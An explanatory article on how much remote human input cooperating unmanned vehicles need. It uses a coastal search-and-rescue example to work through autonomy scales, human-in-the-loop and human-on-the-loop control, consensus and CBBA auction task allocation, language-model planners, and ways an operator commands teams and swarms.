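# How much human input cooperating unmanned vehicles should keep

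## Which decisions a vehicle team makes, and who can make them

An unmanned vehicle is an aircraft, ground vehicle, boat or submarine with nobody aboard, whether or not a person steers it remotely. A vehicle team is two or more unmanned vehicles that work on one mission and exchange information. A swarm is a large team that takes commands as a whole and whose group behaviour comes mostly from local rules. The operator supervises or commands the vehicles from a distance, and remote input is anything the operator sends during the mission. Cooperative control is the set of methods by which several vehicles coordinate their movements and tasks towards a shared goal. It includes task allocation, which determines which vehicle does which task, and in what order.

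A team needs more remote input for some decisions than for others, and one mission involves many kinds of decisions. For example, three drones and a small boat might search a stretch of coast for a missing kayaker, with one operator ashore. The table lists the decisions a person or computer must make during the search. Its last column follows the Defense Science Board's report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), in which outside advisers to the US Department of Defense divided the work of command among three human roles.

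| Decision | In the coast search | Human role it would otherwise fall to |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a vehicle stable | How much power each rotor needs in a gust | Vehicle operator |
| Choosing a path | How to get round a headland or a mast | Vehicle operator |
| Using the sensors | Where to point the camera | Vehicle operator |
| Watching the vehicle's health | When the battery is too low to go on | Vehicle operator |
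| Dividing the mission into tasks | Which coves and patches of water to treat as separate jobs | Team leader |
| Giving out and ordering the tasks | Which drone takes which cove, and which comes first | Team leader |
| Replanning | Who covers a drone's cove when it turns back | Team leader |
| Judging the situation | Whether the tide makes the southern beaches likelier | Mission commander |
| Changing the purpose | Whether to break off and help a second casualty | Mission commander |

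One person can hold all three roles, as the operator does in the coast search. The Board stressed that a computer can also take over or share any of these functions. In practice, automation began with the decisions at the top of the table. The Board found in 2012 that automation was still used most to control single vehicles. The National Research Council's *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (2005) had reported that air, ground and sea vehicles all depended heavily on people to change a mission plan after a surprise.

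### Vehicle autonomy, cooperation and intervention

In everyday use, the word "autonomy" combines three things that a designer can set separately: how much each vehicle can do by itself, how much the vehicles cooperate, and how much the operator intervenes.

Suppose the drones fly fixed waypoints, each over its own cove, while the operator watches the video and confirms sightings. Replacing them with drones that find their own way around cliffs makes each vehicle more autonomous, but does not change how much the drones cooperate or what the operator does. If the drones then share which water they have covered, so that they do not search it twice, they cooperate more, but each drone's flying skill and the operator's work stay the same. Requiring a drone to wait for the operator's approval before it takes over a neighbour's cove then changes only the operator's intervention.

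Official scales have not always separated a vehicle's ability to cooperate from its autonomy. The US Army's ten-level scale for its Future Combat System, which a National Research Council committee reprinted, put "cooperative operations" at level 8 and "collaborative operations" at level 9, above the handling of complex terrain at level 7. Taken literally, this means a vehicle must be able to handle complex terrain before it can work with another. But the same committee described Navy and Air Force programmes in which one ground station controlled several drones that shared their satellite positions to keep their routes apart. These drones cooperated in a modest way despite having little autonomy. Most collaboration among unmanned vehicles at the time went through their operators.

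*Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework Volume I* (2008), a glossary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines cooperation broadly enough to cover all of this: several systems, manned or unmanned, perform a common mission by sharing data or by controlling their actions together. Coordination requires less. For example, two unrelated vehicles coordinate when they settle which of them crosses a narrow bridge first.

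### Automatic, autonomous, and the loop

Bae, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Cooperative Levels of Multiple-Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, call a vehicle automatic if it follows waypoints or a trajectory set in advance, and autonomous if it decides and moves without human intervention, based on its surroundings and its own state at the time. They apply the same distinction to teams. Drones that fly a rehearsed formation cooperate automatically, but their cooperation is autonomous if they share their status and redivide the coast when one of them drops out.

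Definitions differ on whether an autonomous vehicle must do without its operator. Under the NIST definition, a vehicle is autonomous if it receives a mission and accomplishes it "with or without further human-robot interaction". The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations body that regulates shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026, which appears in its *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). The code uses "autonomous" to describe processes and equipment that can, under specified conditions, determine an action without human intervention, so a ship can have some autonomous functions and others that a crew runs.

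The language of loops fits single decisions best. With a human in the loop, the system needs a human decision to proceed. With a human on the loop, the system proceeds while a person watches and can step in. With the human out of the loop, no person takes part. When a drone turns back and its cove needs a new searcher, an operator in the loop has to approve the new plan, and an operator on the loop can cancel it. A practical test is what happens if the operator does nothing, because he is busy or the radio has failed. The cove goes unsearched if the plan needs his approval, but another drone sets out if he can only cancel it.

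Organisations use these labels differently, so the test is worth applying. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) reproduces an American Bureau of Shipping scheme that uses "human in the loop" for a computer that gives a human limited time to veto its action, and even for one that acts first and reports afterwards. By the definitions above, the human is on the loop in both cases.

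The difference between having a human in the loop and on the loop also bears on an objection to the ship code. Working from a draft, Friedman (2026) argues in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* that the code seems to contradict itself, since it defines autonomy as the absence of human intervention and then requires human oversight. Much of the contradiction goes away if the human is on the loop, because a function can then proceed without a human decision while someone is still able to stop it. The objection is stronger against another clause, which expects crew and remote operators to "always be able and prepared to take over", because under that rule people can't fully withdraw from any of the ship's functions.

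### Instructions before launch

Vehicles that operate without human contact still follow instructions people gave them beforehand. The National Research Council committee used the term "scripted" for systems such as guided weapons, which follow a preplanned script and have no human interaction after release. The committee observed that even in highly autonomous systems, people supply the objectives, the rules of engagement and the operating limits. "Supervised" systems also rely on an operator, over a communications link, to make decisions, interpret sensor data and diagnose faults. Teleoperation, in which a person directly steers a vehicle's movements from a distance, requires the most remote input.

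Before the coast search begins, the operator can load the search area, a minimum height over the beach, the battery level at which a drone must head back, and a rule for what counts as a sighting. These instructions all stay in force if the radio then fails. Some instructions are meant specifically for radio failure, such as automatic return to base when communications are lost, which the Defense Science Board listed among the functions that were already proven but under-used in 2012.

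Without the link, the operator can't revise the drones' instructions. If the kayaker's family calls to say that he set out from a different beach, nobody can redirect the drones. The harm from removing remote input therefore depends on how much the operator would have learned after launch, and on whether a rule written in advance could have covered it. Such a rule is easy to write for a low battery but much harder to write for when to abandon one casualty for another.

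### Levels, stages and axes

The best-known classification comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people control undersea vehicles and their manipulators from a distance. It has ten levels, which the National Academies study lists in roughly these terms:

1. The computer offers no help, and the human decides and does everything.
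2. The computer offers a complete set of alternatives.
3. It narrows the set to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. It gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then informs the human.
8. It acts, and informs the human only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the human only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything, acts, and ignores the human.

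The single scale from one to ten mixes advice, authority and reporting. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how much advice the human receives. If the human doesn't respond, the computer holds off at level 5 but acts at level 6. At levels 7 to 9 the computer acts regardless of the human's response, and the levels differ only in what the human is told about the action.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided a decision into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. They wanted designers to choose these degrees carefully because automation changes what people do and does not merely replace them. In the coast search, a camera might gather the images and software might flag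 a pale shape in the surf. The operator would judge whether the shape is a person, and the drone would then descend by itself.

The same split exists in commercial shipping. The certification company Bureau Veritas, whose table the National Academies study also reprints, has a degree called "human delegated", in which the system acquires and analyses the information, the human holds the authority to decide, and the system initiates the action. The four stages don't cover how much the human is told. The table's two highest degrees both put the system in charge of all four stages, but they differ in whether the system informs the human of each decision or only of emergencies.

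Unlike either scheme, the ALFUS framework takes account of how hard the job is. US federal agencies began work on it in 2003, after several had produced their own scales, and NIST published the terminology. The framework describes a system along three axes: mission complexity, environmental complexity, and human independence, meaning how far the vehicle performs without interaction with people. In *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework Volume II*, Huang and Messina (2007) attached a set of metrics to each axis. A drone that needs no help over an open beach in calm air may need a lot under cliffs in a gale, and its ALFUS results differ between the two settings.

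The National Research Council committee had made a similar point with a thermostat, which is wholly autonomous at a trivial task, and a manned fighter, which performs a very complex mission with little automation. When the committee plotted existing unmanned vehicles between these extremes, several fell close to a straight line, with autonomy rising as missions became more complex. The committee had roughly estimated the figures itself, using only three grades of complexity. It took the pattern as a sign that designers were treating autonomy as rising with mission complexity, although they could have chosen the two independently.

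### Five cooperative functions

Each of these schemes can describe a vehicle team, but none separates the decisions a team makes when dividing up its work. Bae and colleagues built their scheme around those decisions, drawing five functions from how a group of people tackles a joint job. For each function, the human may be in the loop (1), on the loop (2) or out of the loop (3).

| Function | In the coast search | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |
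|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Splitting the mission into tasks | Divide the coast into coves and open water | A1 | A2 | A3 |
| B. Matching tasks to abilities | Note that the boat cannot inspect a cliff ledge and a drone cannot lift a person | B1 | B2 | B3 |
| C. Allocating the tasks | Decide which drone takes which cove | C1 | C2 | C3 |
| D. Ordering the tasks | Decide which cove each drone searches first | D1 | D2 | D3 |
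| E. Reallocating | Deal with new tasks and unfinished ones | E1 | E2 | E3 |

Three possibilities for each of five functions give 3⁵ = 243 profiles. In the paper's example, a human pilot at a ground control station breaks the mission into tasks (A1) and checks which vehicles can do which tasks (B1). The station sends the results to the vehicles, which divide the tasks among themselves by bidding in an auction algorithm (C3) and put their own tasks in order without a central controller (D3). If new tasks turn up, particular vehicles receive them while the pilot monitors (E2). This profile is written A1-B1-C3-D3-E2.

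The five letters are worth keeping because profiles that describe different jobs can have the same total. The digits in the example profile add up to 10, as do those in A2-B2-C2-D2-E2, and 51 of the 243 profiles share that total. In A2-B2-C2-D2-E2, the software handles every function and the operator watches all of them. In the example profile, the operator does the early planning personally and has no part in allocation or ordering. The two jobs call for different screens and different training.

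The scheme does not distinguish human work done before launch from work done over the radio during the mission. A human "in the loop" for functions A and B may do either. With that distinction added, the profile also helps show which functions need remote input. If the pilot finishes A and B before launch, A1 and B1 need no link during the mission. C3 and D3 require the vehicles to communicate with one another but not with the pilot. E2, the monitoring of new tasks, is then the only function in the example that depends on contact with a human after launch.

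The paper proposes the scheme and illustrates it with a scenario, but does not test it. The scheme covers only the middle of the earlier table, which ran from rotor power to the purpose of the mission. It leaves out flying, recognising a person in the water and calling off the search. The paper also concludes that the system in its example needs better technology for A, B and E so that its level can rise. This treats a 3 as better than a 1, but whether it is depends on what the human was contributing, which a profile does not record.

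### The objection to single scales

By 2012 the Defense Science Board had read many Pentagon-funded studies of "levels of autonomy", and it advised the department to abandon the idea. Its main complaint was that such levels focus attention on the computer, when results depend on how the computer and its operator work together. The levels also wrongly imply that a vehicle can operate at one level for a whole mission. Several functions run at once, and the computer and operator divide the work differently in each. For example, a drone holds its height by itself while its operator decides whether the camera shows a person. The division also changes between take-off, search and return.

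The Board thought that the trouble came partly from a misreading of Sheridan's levels. He had meant them as a vocabulary for describing the state of interaction at a given moment, but others had treated them as a roadmap, with each level harder to reach than the last. Programmes that followed the roadmap added functions to the machine and neglected the interfaces that showed an operator what it was doing. The designs coped badly with surprises, and extra staff had to make up for their shortcomings. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that the descriptions had been "taken more seriously than were expected", as quoted in an essay from the STS Roundtable. The essay adds that a one-dimensional scale can represent only cases in which more automation means less human control. In many other cases, more automation gives the human more control. For example, a drone that hovers by itself lets its operator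 hold the camera on a ledge that he could never keep in view while flying by hand.

The Board proposed assessing a design by three things instead of levels: which human role a function supports, how the division of labour changes over the phases of a mission, and what burdens the automation creates elsewhere in the system. Its example of such a burden was the Predator drone, which gathered so much data that the number of analysts needed to sort it rose by 30 per cent, so less work at the controls did not mean fewer people overall.

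Bae and colleagues' five-part profile avoids some of this criticism because it gives each function its own entry, and a designer could write a new profile for each phase of the mission. The Board's first complaint still applies, because E2 records that a person is monitoring, but not whether that person can see enough, or has enough time, to catch a mistake.

Regulators have moved towards the function-by-function view. In 2018 the IMO sorted ships into four degrees of autonomy, but recognised that a ship might operate at several in one voyage. Under its 2026 code, the description of a ship's modes of operation should identify which functions are autonomous or remotely operated, which human or software agent performs each, and who supervises it and from where. The mode may change from one phase of the voyage to the next. The code is voluntary and covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or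 more (U.S. Coast Guard, 2026), so it would not cover the search boat.

Scales are still useful for some purposes. When applied to one function in one phase, Sheridan and Verplank's levels specify precisely whether the computer must wait for approval, as they were meant to. Buyers and engineers can use scales to roughly compare systems with similar missions. Scales can also help with design. The National Research Council committee wanted designers to compare versions of a vehicle with different degrees of autonomy, as they already did with range and endurance, because more autonomy requires more processing and sensing but reduces the need for communications and staff.

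## How vehicles divide the work without an operator

In the coast search, the drones can most easily take over the team leader's decisions. To share out the coves without an operator, the vehicles must be able to agree, over their own radio links, on facts they have measured differently, and turn those facts into a job list for each vehicle.

### Agreeing on a number

Suppose three drones have each estimated how fast the current is carrying the kayak along the coast, and their answers are 3, 6 and 12 metres a minute. A consensus algorithm lets them settle on one figure even if some of them cannot hear each other. Each drone repeatedly moves its estimate part of the way towards those of its neighbours, meaning the vehicles it can hear. Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007), in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, give the rule as

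xᵢ(k + 1) = xᵢ(k) + ε Σⱼ aᵢⱼ [xⱼ(k) − xᵢ(k)]

Here xᵢ(k) is vehicle i's estimate after k rounds, the sum runs over its neighbours j, aᵢⱼ is the weight it gives to neighbour j, and ε is the step size.

If the drones fly in a line, the middle one receives messages from both of the others, and the outer two receive messages only from the middle one. With every weight set to 1 and ε set to 1/3, the first drone moves a third of the way from 3 to 6 in the first round, reaching 4. The middle drone has one neighbour 3 below it and the other 6 above it, a net difference of 3, so it rises by 1.

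| Round | First drone | Middle drone | Last drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 3 | 5.67 | 7 | 8.33 |

The estimates approach 7, the average of the three starting values. After the first round, each round removes a third of the remaining disagreement. If the outer drones could also exchange estimates with each other, the same rule would bring all three to 7 in one round.

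Olfati-Saber and colleagues prove that the vehicles approach agreement from any starting values if information can travel from every vehicle to every other, directly or through others, and ε is small enough. With weights of 1, ε must be less than 1 divided by the largest number of neighbours any vehicle has, which is 1/2 here. The vehicles agree on the plain average of their starting values if each one's incoming and outgoing weights have the same total, and on a weighted average otherwise. A similar rule can hold a formation, with each vehicle aiming for a set offset from its neighbours.

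The drones can agree on a wrong figure. If one drone ignores its neighbours and keeps reporting 12, the other two drift up to 12. If two drones each hold to a different figure, the team never agrees. An operator with a tide table might see that 12 was absurd, but the rule only compares the estimates with one another.

### One planner or many

Vehicles cannot divide up a coast by averaging, because a drone either searches a cove or doesn't. The most direct way to allocate tasks is central planning, in which one computer collects the position, battery level and abilities of every vehicle and works out the whole plan. The computer can be ashore or aboard one of the vehicles, and it can run without a human operator.

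A central planner can weigh combinations that no single vehicle would consider, but there are about 240 million ways to divide even ten coves among three drones and order each drone's visits. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), who present a system for supervising large robot fleets in *HECTOR*, judge that central optimisation can come close to the best plan but does not suit large fleets or missions that keep changing. A central planner is also a single point of failure, and it cannot direct a vehicle that is out of contact.

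In distributed planning, each vehicle plans its own part using its own data and the messages it receives. Lott and Honary (2026), who compared six such methods in simulation in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, describe distributed planning as potentially more resilient and responsive, but vehicles with different information may claim the same task or take poor routes. As a compromise, every vehicle can run the same planner for the whole team and carry out only its own part. The vehicles' plans may conflict if their data differ, so such teams often run a consensus algorithm on the data first, as *Task Allocation for Autonomous Machines using Computational Intelligence and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains.

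### The consensus-based bundle algorithm

The consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA), which Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, introduced, asks the vehicles to agree on much less. They don't need to know one another's positions or routes, only who has made the highest bid for each task. It works as follows:

1. Each vehicle builds a list of tasks, called a bundle. It calculates how much each task would add to the score of its current plan, trying the task at every point in its route. This addition is the task's marginal gain, and it serves as the vehicle's bid. The vehicle adds the task with the largest gain, skipping any task for which it knows of a higher bid, and continues until the bundle is full or nothing is left to add.
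2. It exchanges information with its neighbours: the highest bids it knows of, which vehicles made them, and when it last had news of each vehicle, which shows whose information is newer.
3. If another vehicle has outbid it for a task, it gives up that task and every task it added afterwards.
4. It fills the gaps in its bundle, and the process repeats until the bids stop changing.

The reason for step 3 is that the vehicle based its later bids on also doing the lost task. A drone may have bid high for a distant cove only because it planned to search the cove next to it.

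Suppose drones A and B divide three coves between them, and each can take at most two. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that a cove's value to a drone does not depend on which other coves that drone has.

| | Cove 1 | Cove 2 | Cove 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to A | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Value to B | 9 | 4 | 7 |

Vehicle A picks cove 1 and then cove 2. Vehicle B picks cove 1 and then cove 3. When they exchange bids, A's 10 beats B's 9 for cove 1, so B gives up cove 1 and also cove 3, which it added later. B then picks again. It cannot beat A's bids for coves 1 and 2, but no other vehicle has bid for cove 3, so B wins it back with a bid of 7. A has coves 1 and 2 and B has cove 3, for a total of 10 + 8 + 7 = 25. No other division scores higher.

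Now the kayaker's family calls about a different beach, and the operator adds it as task 4 without assigning it to a drone. It is worth 6 to A and 12 to B. In a fresh run, A again picks coves 1 and 2, while B picks task 4 and then cove 1. A outbids B for cove 1 as before, but this time B had picked nothing after cove 1, so it keeps task 4 and fills its free place with cove 3. The total is 10 + 8 + 12 + 7 = 37.

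### What CBBA guarantees

CBBA produces a conflict-free plan, in which no task is assigned to two vehicles, if the network is strongly connected. Liu and Zhang (2026) explain in *CC-OPI* that the links need not all work at once, as long as those that exist at different moments within a limited period together connect the whole team. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues used CBBA in OPS-USERS, an experimental system in which one operator supervised several vehicles. Their version could plan ten tasks for four vehicles in under a second.

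A conflict-free plan may not be the best one. Suppose each drone has room for only one cove. Cove 1 is worth 10 to drone A and 9 to drone B, while cove 2 is worth 9 to A and 0 to B. A wins cove 1 and B gets nothing of value, for a total of 10, but swapping the coves would score 18. CBBA guarantees at least half of the best possible score, provided that adding tasks to a bundle never raises the marginal gain of another. Some missions break this condition. For example, picking up the kayaker by boat may be useless unless a drone guides the boat in. In *Decentralized Task Allocation with Coupled Constraints in Complex Missions*, Whitten, Choi and colleagues extended CBBA to tasks whose value depends on whether the team has assigned another task, or on their timing relative to others.

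Lost messages do the most harm when the vehicles try to settle the whole plan before they move. Lott and Honary gave four simulated robots ten targets and up to 500 rounds of messages to reach a complete plan and keep to it. A version of CBBA that lets robots exchange bids at different times succeeded in 98 of 100 trials with perfect links, but in only 9 when half of the messages were lost at random. Two other methods succeeded every time. One of them, DMCHBA, has each robot compute the same team plan from shared data, and it had an advantage in this test because every robot started with identical data.

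Lost messages did much less damage when the robots replanned as they went. DGA, a method that improves its plans by trial and selection, kept to a complete plan in only 4 of the 100 trials in which half the messages were lost. But in full simulated missions with 40 per cent of messages lost, the longest route any robot travelled under DGA rose by only 11 per cent.

A team can also split into groups that are out of range of each other, and Liu and Zhang describe how drones from different groups then head for the same distant task. When the groups meet again, the higher bid wins even if the losing drone has already flown most of the way, so drones can keep switching tasks. Liu and Zhang's algorithm makes each drone favour its own area and protects a task from reassignment when a drone is about to finish it. In simulated rescue missions with a radio range of 250 metres, it completed about 80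 per cent of tasks. That was about seven percentage points more than CBBA's rules achieved when the drones applied them in flight, and roughly 20 more than methods that fixed the plan before departure. It required more messages and some duplicated travel.

Vehicles running ordinary CBBA communicate continuously, and heavy radio traffic can cause messages to be lost. In *Event Driven CBBA with Reduced Communication*, Sao, Ho and colleagues (2025) show that vehicles that communicate only in response to events can produce plans as good as ordinary CBBA's with up to 52 per cent fewer messages.

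### What the vehicles cannot work out for themselves

All of these methods maximise a score that a person has to choose. Lott and Honary measured the longest route, which determines when the last robot finishes, and the team's total distance. In their planning test, DMCHBA's plans had a median longest route of 22.5 steps and a median total of 70. Plans from HIPC, in which each robot predicts what its teammates will do, had a longest route of 40 steps but a total of 51.5. Finishing early matters more when a kayaker is in cold water, while a routine survey might do better to save battery power. Someone can make that choice before launch, so it requires remote input only if priorities change afterwards.

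The vehicles can write part of the task list themselves. In OPS-USERS, a vehicle that had tracked a target scheduled a return visit, timed by how quickly the target's position would become uncertain, and the planner also scheduled refuelling. In *HECTOR*, the operator can release a mission without knowing how many jobs it will involve or where they are, and the robots discover them on the way. One simulated fleet of 80 robots completed 30 tasks made up of 450 such jobs. In both systems, though, the designers had foreseen the kinds of job the vehicles would add. The drones in the coast search cannot detect the family's phone call, so somebody has to enter task 4.

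A harder problem arises when the scoring formula leaves out a relevant fact. *Extending Consensus-based Task Allocation Algorithms with Bid Intercession to Foster Mixed-Initiative* (Guillet, Grand and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which three robots must deliver medical supplies after an earthquake. The auction correctly follows its rules and gives the task to a ground robot, which bid 10 against two drones' 8 and 6 because it is closest. This plan is dangerous because aftershocks have weakened the building, which the heavy robot could bring down, and a fallen power line lies across its route. The operator knows about both hazards, but the robots' sensors missed the power line.

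The same kind of omission can waste a search without endangering anyone. Suppose fog fills cove 1, and only drone B has a heat-sensing camera that can find a person there. If the bids reflect distance alone, the drones still choose the plan that scores 25, but A will find nothing in cove 1, so the plan is worth only 15. Giving coves 1 and 3 to B and cove 2 to A would be worth 24, and CBBA finds this division by itself once A's value for cove 1 is set to 0. Engineers could include fog in the formula, but Guillet and colleagues point out that every added factor needs more data and computing, which can delay decisions as the team grows. Their case for an operator is stronger after a disaster, where the next surprise is hard to predict, than for a routine survey of familiar ground.

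Computing time also limits how far ahead the vehicles can plan. When an OPS-USERS vehicle had time to spare, it could compare possible search paths and take the one most likely to reveal new targets. It kept a map of the chance that each patch of ground hid a target, and after each look it multiplied that chance by the fraction of the patch still unseen. The number of paths grows exponentially with their length, so the vehicles planned only four waypoints ahead to be able to replan every second.

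With three choices at each waypoint, four waypoints give 81 paths and ten give 59,049. A promising bay eight waypoints away would not affect the drone's choice, so it could keep searching unpromising water nearby. Cummings and colleagues relied on the operator to prevent this by adding search tasks in distant areas. With three choices per waypoint, a computer a thousand times faster could check every path only about six waypoints further. To look much further ahead, a planner has to skip most paths, so it needs a way to guess which ones are worth checking.

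### Learned and language-model planners

Learned models can make such guesses. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) describe a system from their company, MSBAI, in which learned models predict what will happen and propose actions. Fixed rules check each important action against hard limits. A validated physical model or algorithm then makes the final decision, because a learned model can be confidently wrong in conditions its training didn't cover. The long-range predictions help with the limited planning horizon, and the company has used the system to coordinate simulated teams of 200 aircraft. However, its strongest results come from engineering simulations and tracking objects in orbit.

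Language models do more to narrow the gap in the task list. In *Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams via Partial Delegation* (2026), a language model receives a mission in words, a description of the team and a partial map. It plans and allocates tasks but leaves part of the coordination to conventional multi-robot methods. The system consults the model again after certain events or when its information becomes stale. Earlier language-model planners assumed that only the robots' own actions changed their surroundings. This one ran in a simulated city search with a spreading fire, where a task list could be out of date within a minute.

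Language models may also help with facts that a scoring formula omits. *HEROIC* (2026) gives a drone and a ground robot a language model each. The two explore an unfamiliar scene, tell each other in ordinary language what they have learned, and divide the work by what each can physically perceive. They can mention a fallen power line even if the bidding formula has no term for one. But one of the robots must first notice the line. In the earthquake example none did, and only the operator knew that the building was weak.

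*Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (2026) gives the language model a much smaller role. A small model turns the operator's speech into a structured task, and conventional planners decide which drone does it. The designers avoided large cloud models because they respond too slowly for supervising a swarm, and they didn't let the language model issue flight commands because an invented instruction could cause a crash. The operator can add tasks more quickly but still has to decide what they should be.

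This caution partly reflects older models. Grosvenor and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis for their view that language models are often unreliable when they plan alone, and the models have improved greatly since then. But even a much better model would not by itself provide a proof that two drones will never claim the same cove. A designer can keep that guarantee by having the language model write the task list and CBBA divide it up. If the model invents a task, CBBA will allocate it like any other, so a rule or a person has to catch the mistake before bidding starts.

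## How an operator intervenes: commands, approvals and requests for help

When the kayaker's family calls about a different beach, the operator can fly a drone there by hand, give it a route, or add the beach to the task list and let the auction pick which drone goes. The less detail he sends, the more the vehicles have to work out for themselves. The table starts with the most detailed input.

| Form of input | What the operator sends in the coast search | What the vehicles work out |
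|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Stick movements that fly one drone along the beach | Balance and rotor power |
| Waypoints | Five points for one drone to fly through | The flight between the points, and how to avoid obstacles |
| Added task | "Search the northern beach" | Which drone goes, when, and by what route |
| Priority area | A line around the southern coves, marked urgent | How to rearrange the existing tasks |
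| Changed objective | Finish early, even if it uses more battery power | A new plan for the whole team |
| Play | "Sweep the bay in line" | Each drone's place, timing and route |

Teleoperation gives the operator the finest control but takes nearly all of his attention. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixed-reality headset display in which a pilot watches miniature drones inspect a model city and can take over any of them with two joysticks. The pilot can fly only one drone at a time, while the others carry on by themselves. An early version zoomed in on the selected drone and followed it, but pilots lost track of the wider mission. Teleoperation can therefore lead to problems with the drones that nobody is flying, as well as errors caused by a clumsy movement or a delay on the radio link.

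A FleetScape pilot can also place waypoints on the model. The drone fits them into its own pathfinding and collision avoidance, flies them, and then resumes its inspection at the nearest surface. Waypoints fail when circumstances change because they specify a route but not the reason for it. For example, a drone sent around a bank of fog keeps taking the detour after the fog lifts.

In directed autonomy, the operator only adds tasks and marks priority areas, and the vehicles plan and move by themselves. In HECTOR, the fleet system that Wang and colleagues built, the operator can release a mission by voice, text or template. The software breaks it into tasks, works out which must come first, and chooses how many teams to form. A request can fail because the fleet has too few robots of the right type, which software can detect. A wrongly described task is harder to detect because the vehicles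 can still carry it out efficiently, for example by searching the wrong beach.

To handle priorities, HECTOR penalises a plan for each mission's remaining steps, multiplied by that mission's weight, so raising a mission's weight favours plans that advance it. But teams finish the tasks they have started, so an urgent job may have to wait for a routine one. If an operator marks every area as equally urgent, the planner cannot use urgency to choose between them.

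Changing the objective affects every vehicle at once, and the effect can be abrupt. Suppose a planner scores each plan by adding its longest route to its total distance times a weight, then picks the plan with the lowest score. It has two plans from Lott and Honary's planning test, one with a longest route of 22.5 steps and a total of 70, the other with 40 and 51.5. At a weight of 0.9, the first plan scores 85.5 and the second 86.35, so the planner picks the first. At a weight of 1, they score 92.5 and 91.5, so it picks the second. The operator could raise the weight from 0 to 0.9 and see no change, then raise it to 1 and make the search take nearly twice as long.

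A play is a named group manoeuvre that designers work out in advance. Miller and Parasuraman developed the idea in their Playbook, which borrows from team sports, where one call tells every player what to do. *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams* (Goodrich, Sujit and colleagues, 2011) reports that simple plays such as grouping and searching had worked with simulated teams of 50 to 200 robots, and harder ones such as a coordinated rendezvous with smaller teams. Operators have also used plays in a field exercise with 100 robots. A play fails when the situation breaks an assumption its designers made. For example, if a sweep in line was designed for open water, a headland can cut the line in two.

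### How the operator's effort grows

How much work a large team causes its operator depends on more than the amount of detail in each command. In *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, Sycara and Lewis classify commands by how the operator's effort grows with the number of vehicles, n, using the notation computer scientists use for the running time of algorithms. The table counts the operator's actions in an example of each class.

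| Class of effort | Example | 3 drones | 10 drones | 30 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, O(1) | Draw one line around the search area | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Proportional, O(n) | Check one sighting from each drone | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| Faster-growing, O(>n) | Settle the timing between every pair of drones | 3 | 45 | 435 |

When vehicles depend on one another and the operator has to coordinate them, the operator's effort grows faster than the number of vehicles. Sycara and Lewis give the example of two robots pushing a box. When one robot pushes its corner, the box turns, so the operator has to move the other robot to straighten it and then return to the first.

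The same form of input can belong to different classes. The effort of setting waypoints for independent drones is proportional to the number of drones, but it grows faster than that if the drones must all arrive at the same moment. A second operator can take over half of a group of independent vehicles, but helps much less if the vehicles depend on one another, because the two operators then have to coordinate as well.

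Keeping the operator's effort constant requires vehicles that coordinate by themselves, as in the auctions and consensus methods described earlier. Sycara and Lewis point out that designers fix the behaviour of such groups beforehand, so operators find it hard to give them more than simple orders, such as moving to a new area. Role-based systems such as Playbook allow more complex orders, but the messages they need slow them down badly in very large teams.

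### Steering a swarm

A swarm avoids that bottleneck because each member reacts only to its neighbours. The operator then has no individual job lists to edit, and his commands must work through those reactions. Goodrich and colleagues write a member's next state as the sum of two responses:

xᵢ(t + 1) = fᵢ(xᵢ(t), the other members' states) + gᵢ(xᵢ(t), uᵢ(t))

Here xᵢ is the state of member i (such as its position and velocity), f is its response to other members, and g is its response to the operator's signal u. Ordinary members have only f. A leader has only g, so it responds only to the operator, and the others follow it. A predator also responds only to the operator, but the others flee from it, as sheep do from a dog. A stakeholder has both f and g, so it draws the group towards the operator's goal but is also influenced by the group.

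In simulations, leaders influenced the group more effectively than predators. Group members in these tests switched to a different rule when they met a leader or predator, which changed the group's structure. When members did not switch rules, the group kept its structure, but the operator needed more than one leader and risked splitting the group. Stakeholders kept their influence over some kinds of group better than leaders did, perhaps because a leader that ignores its followers can leave them behind.

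The operator can also broadcast a value that every member uses. In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) gave 21 people a simulated swarm of 40 ground robots. Participants could stop the robots, give them a common heading or switch on a spacing rule, which moved robots apart if they were closer than 1.5 metres and together if they were more than 3 metres apart. One broadcast takes the same effort for 40 robots as for 400. But the same value applies everywhere, and a spacing that suits open water may be too wide for a narrow inlet.

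An operator can influence part of a swarm by drawing a box around some robots and giving them a new behaviour, or by placing a beacon that affects any robot nearby. Sycara and Lewis describe a comparison of these methods in which 32 participants directed swarms to gather information that appeared at random places. In open surroundings, a program written for the task did better than the participants. As obstacles and walls increased, the program's simple rule no longer fitted the surroundings. Its scores fell more than the participants' scores, and participants who selected robots with a box overtook it.

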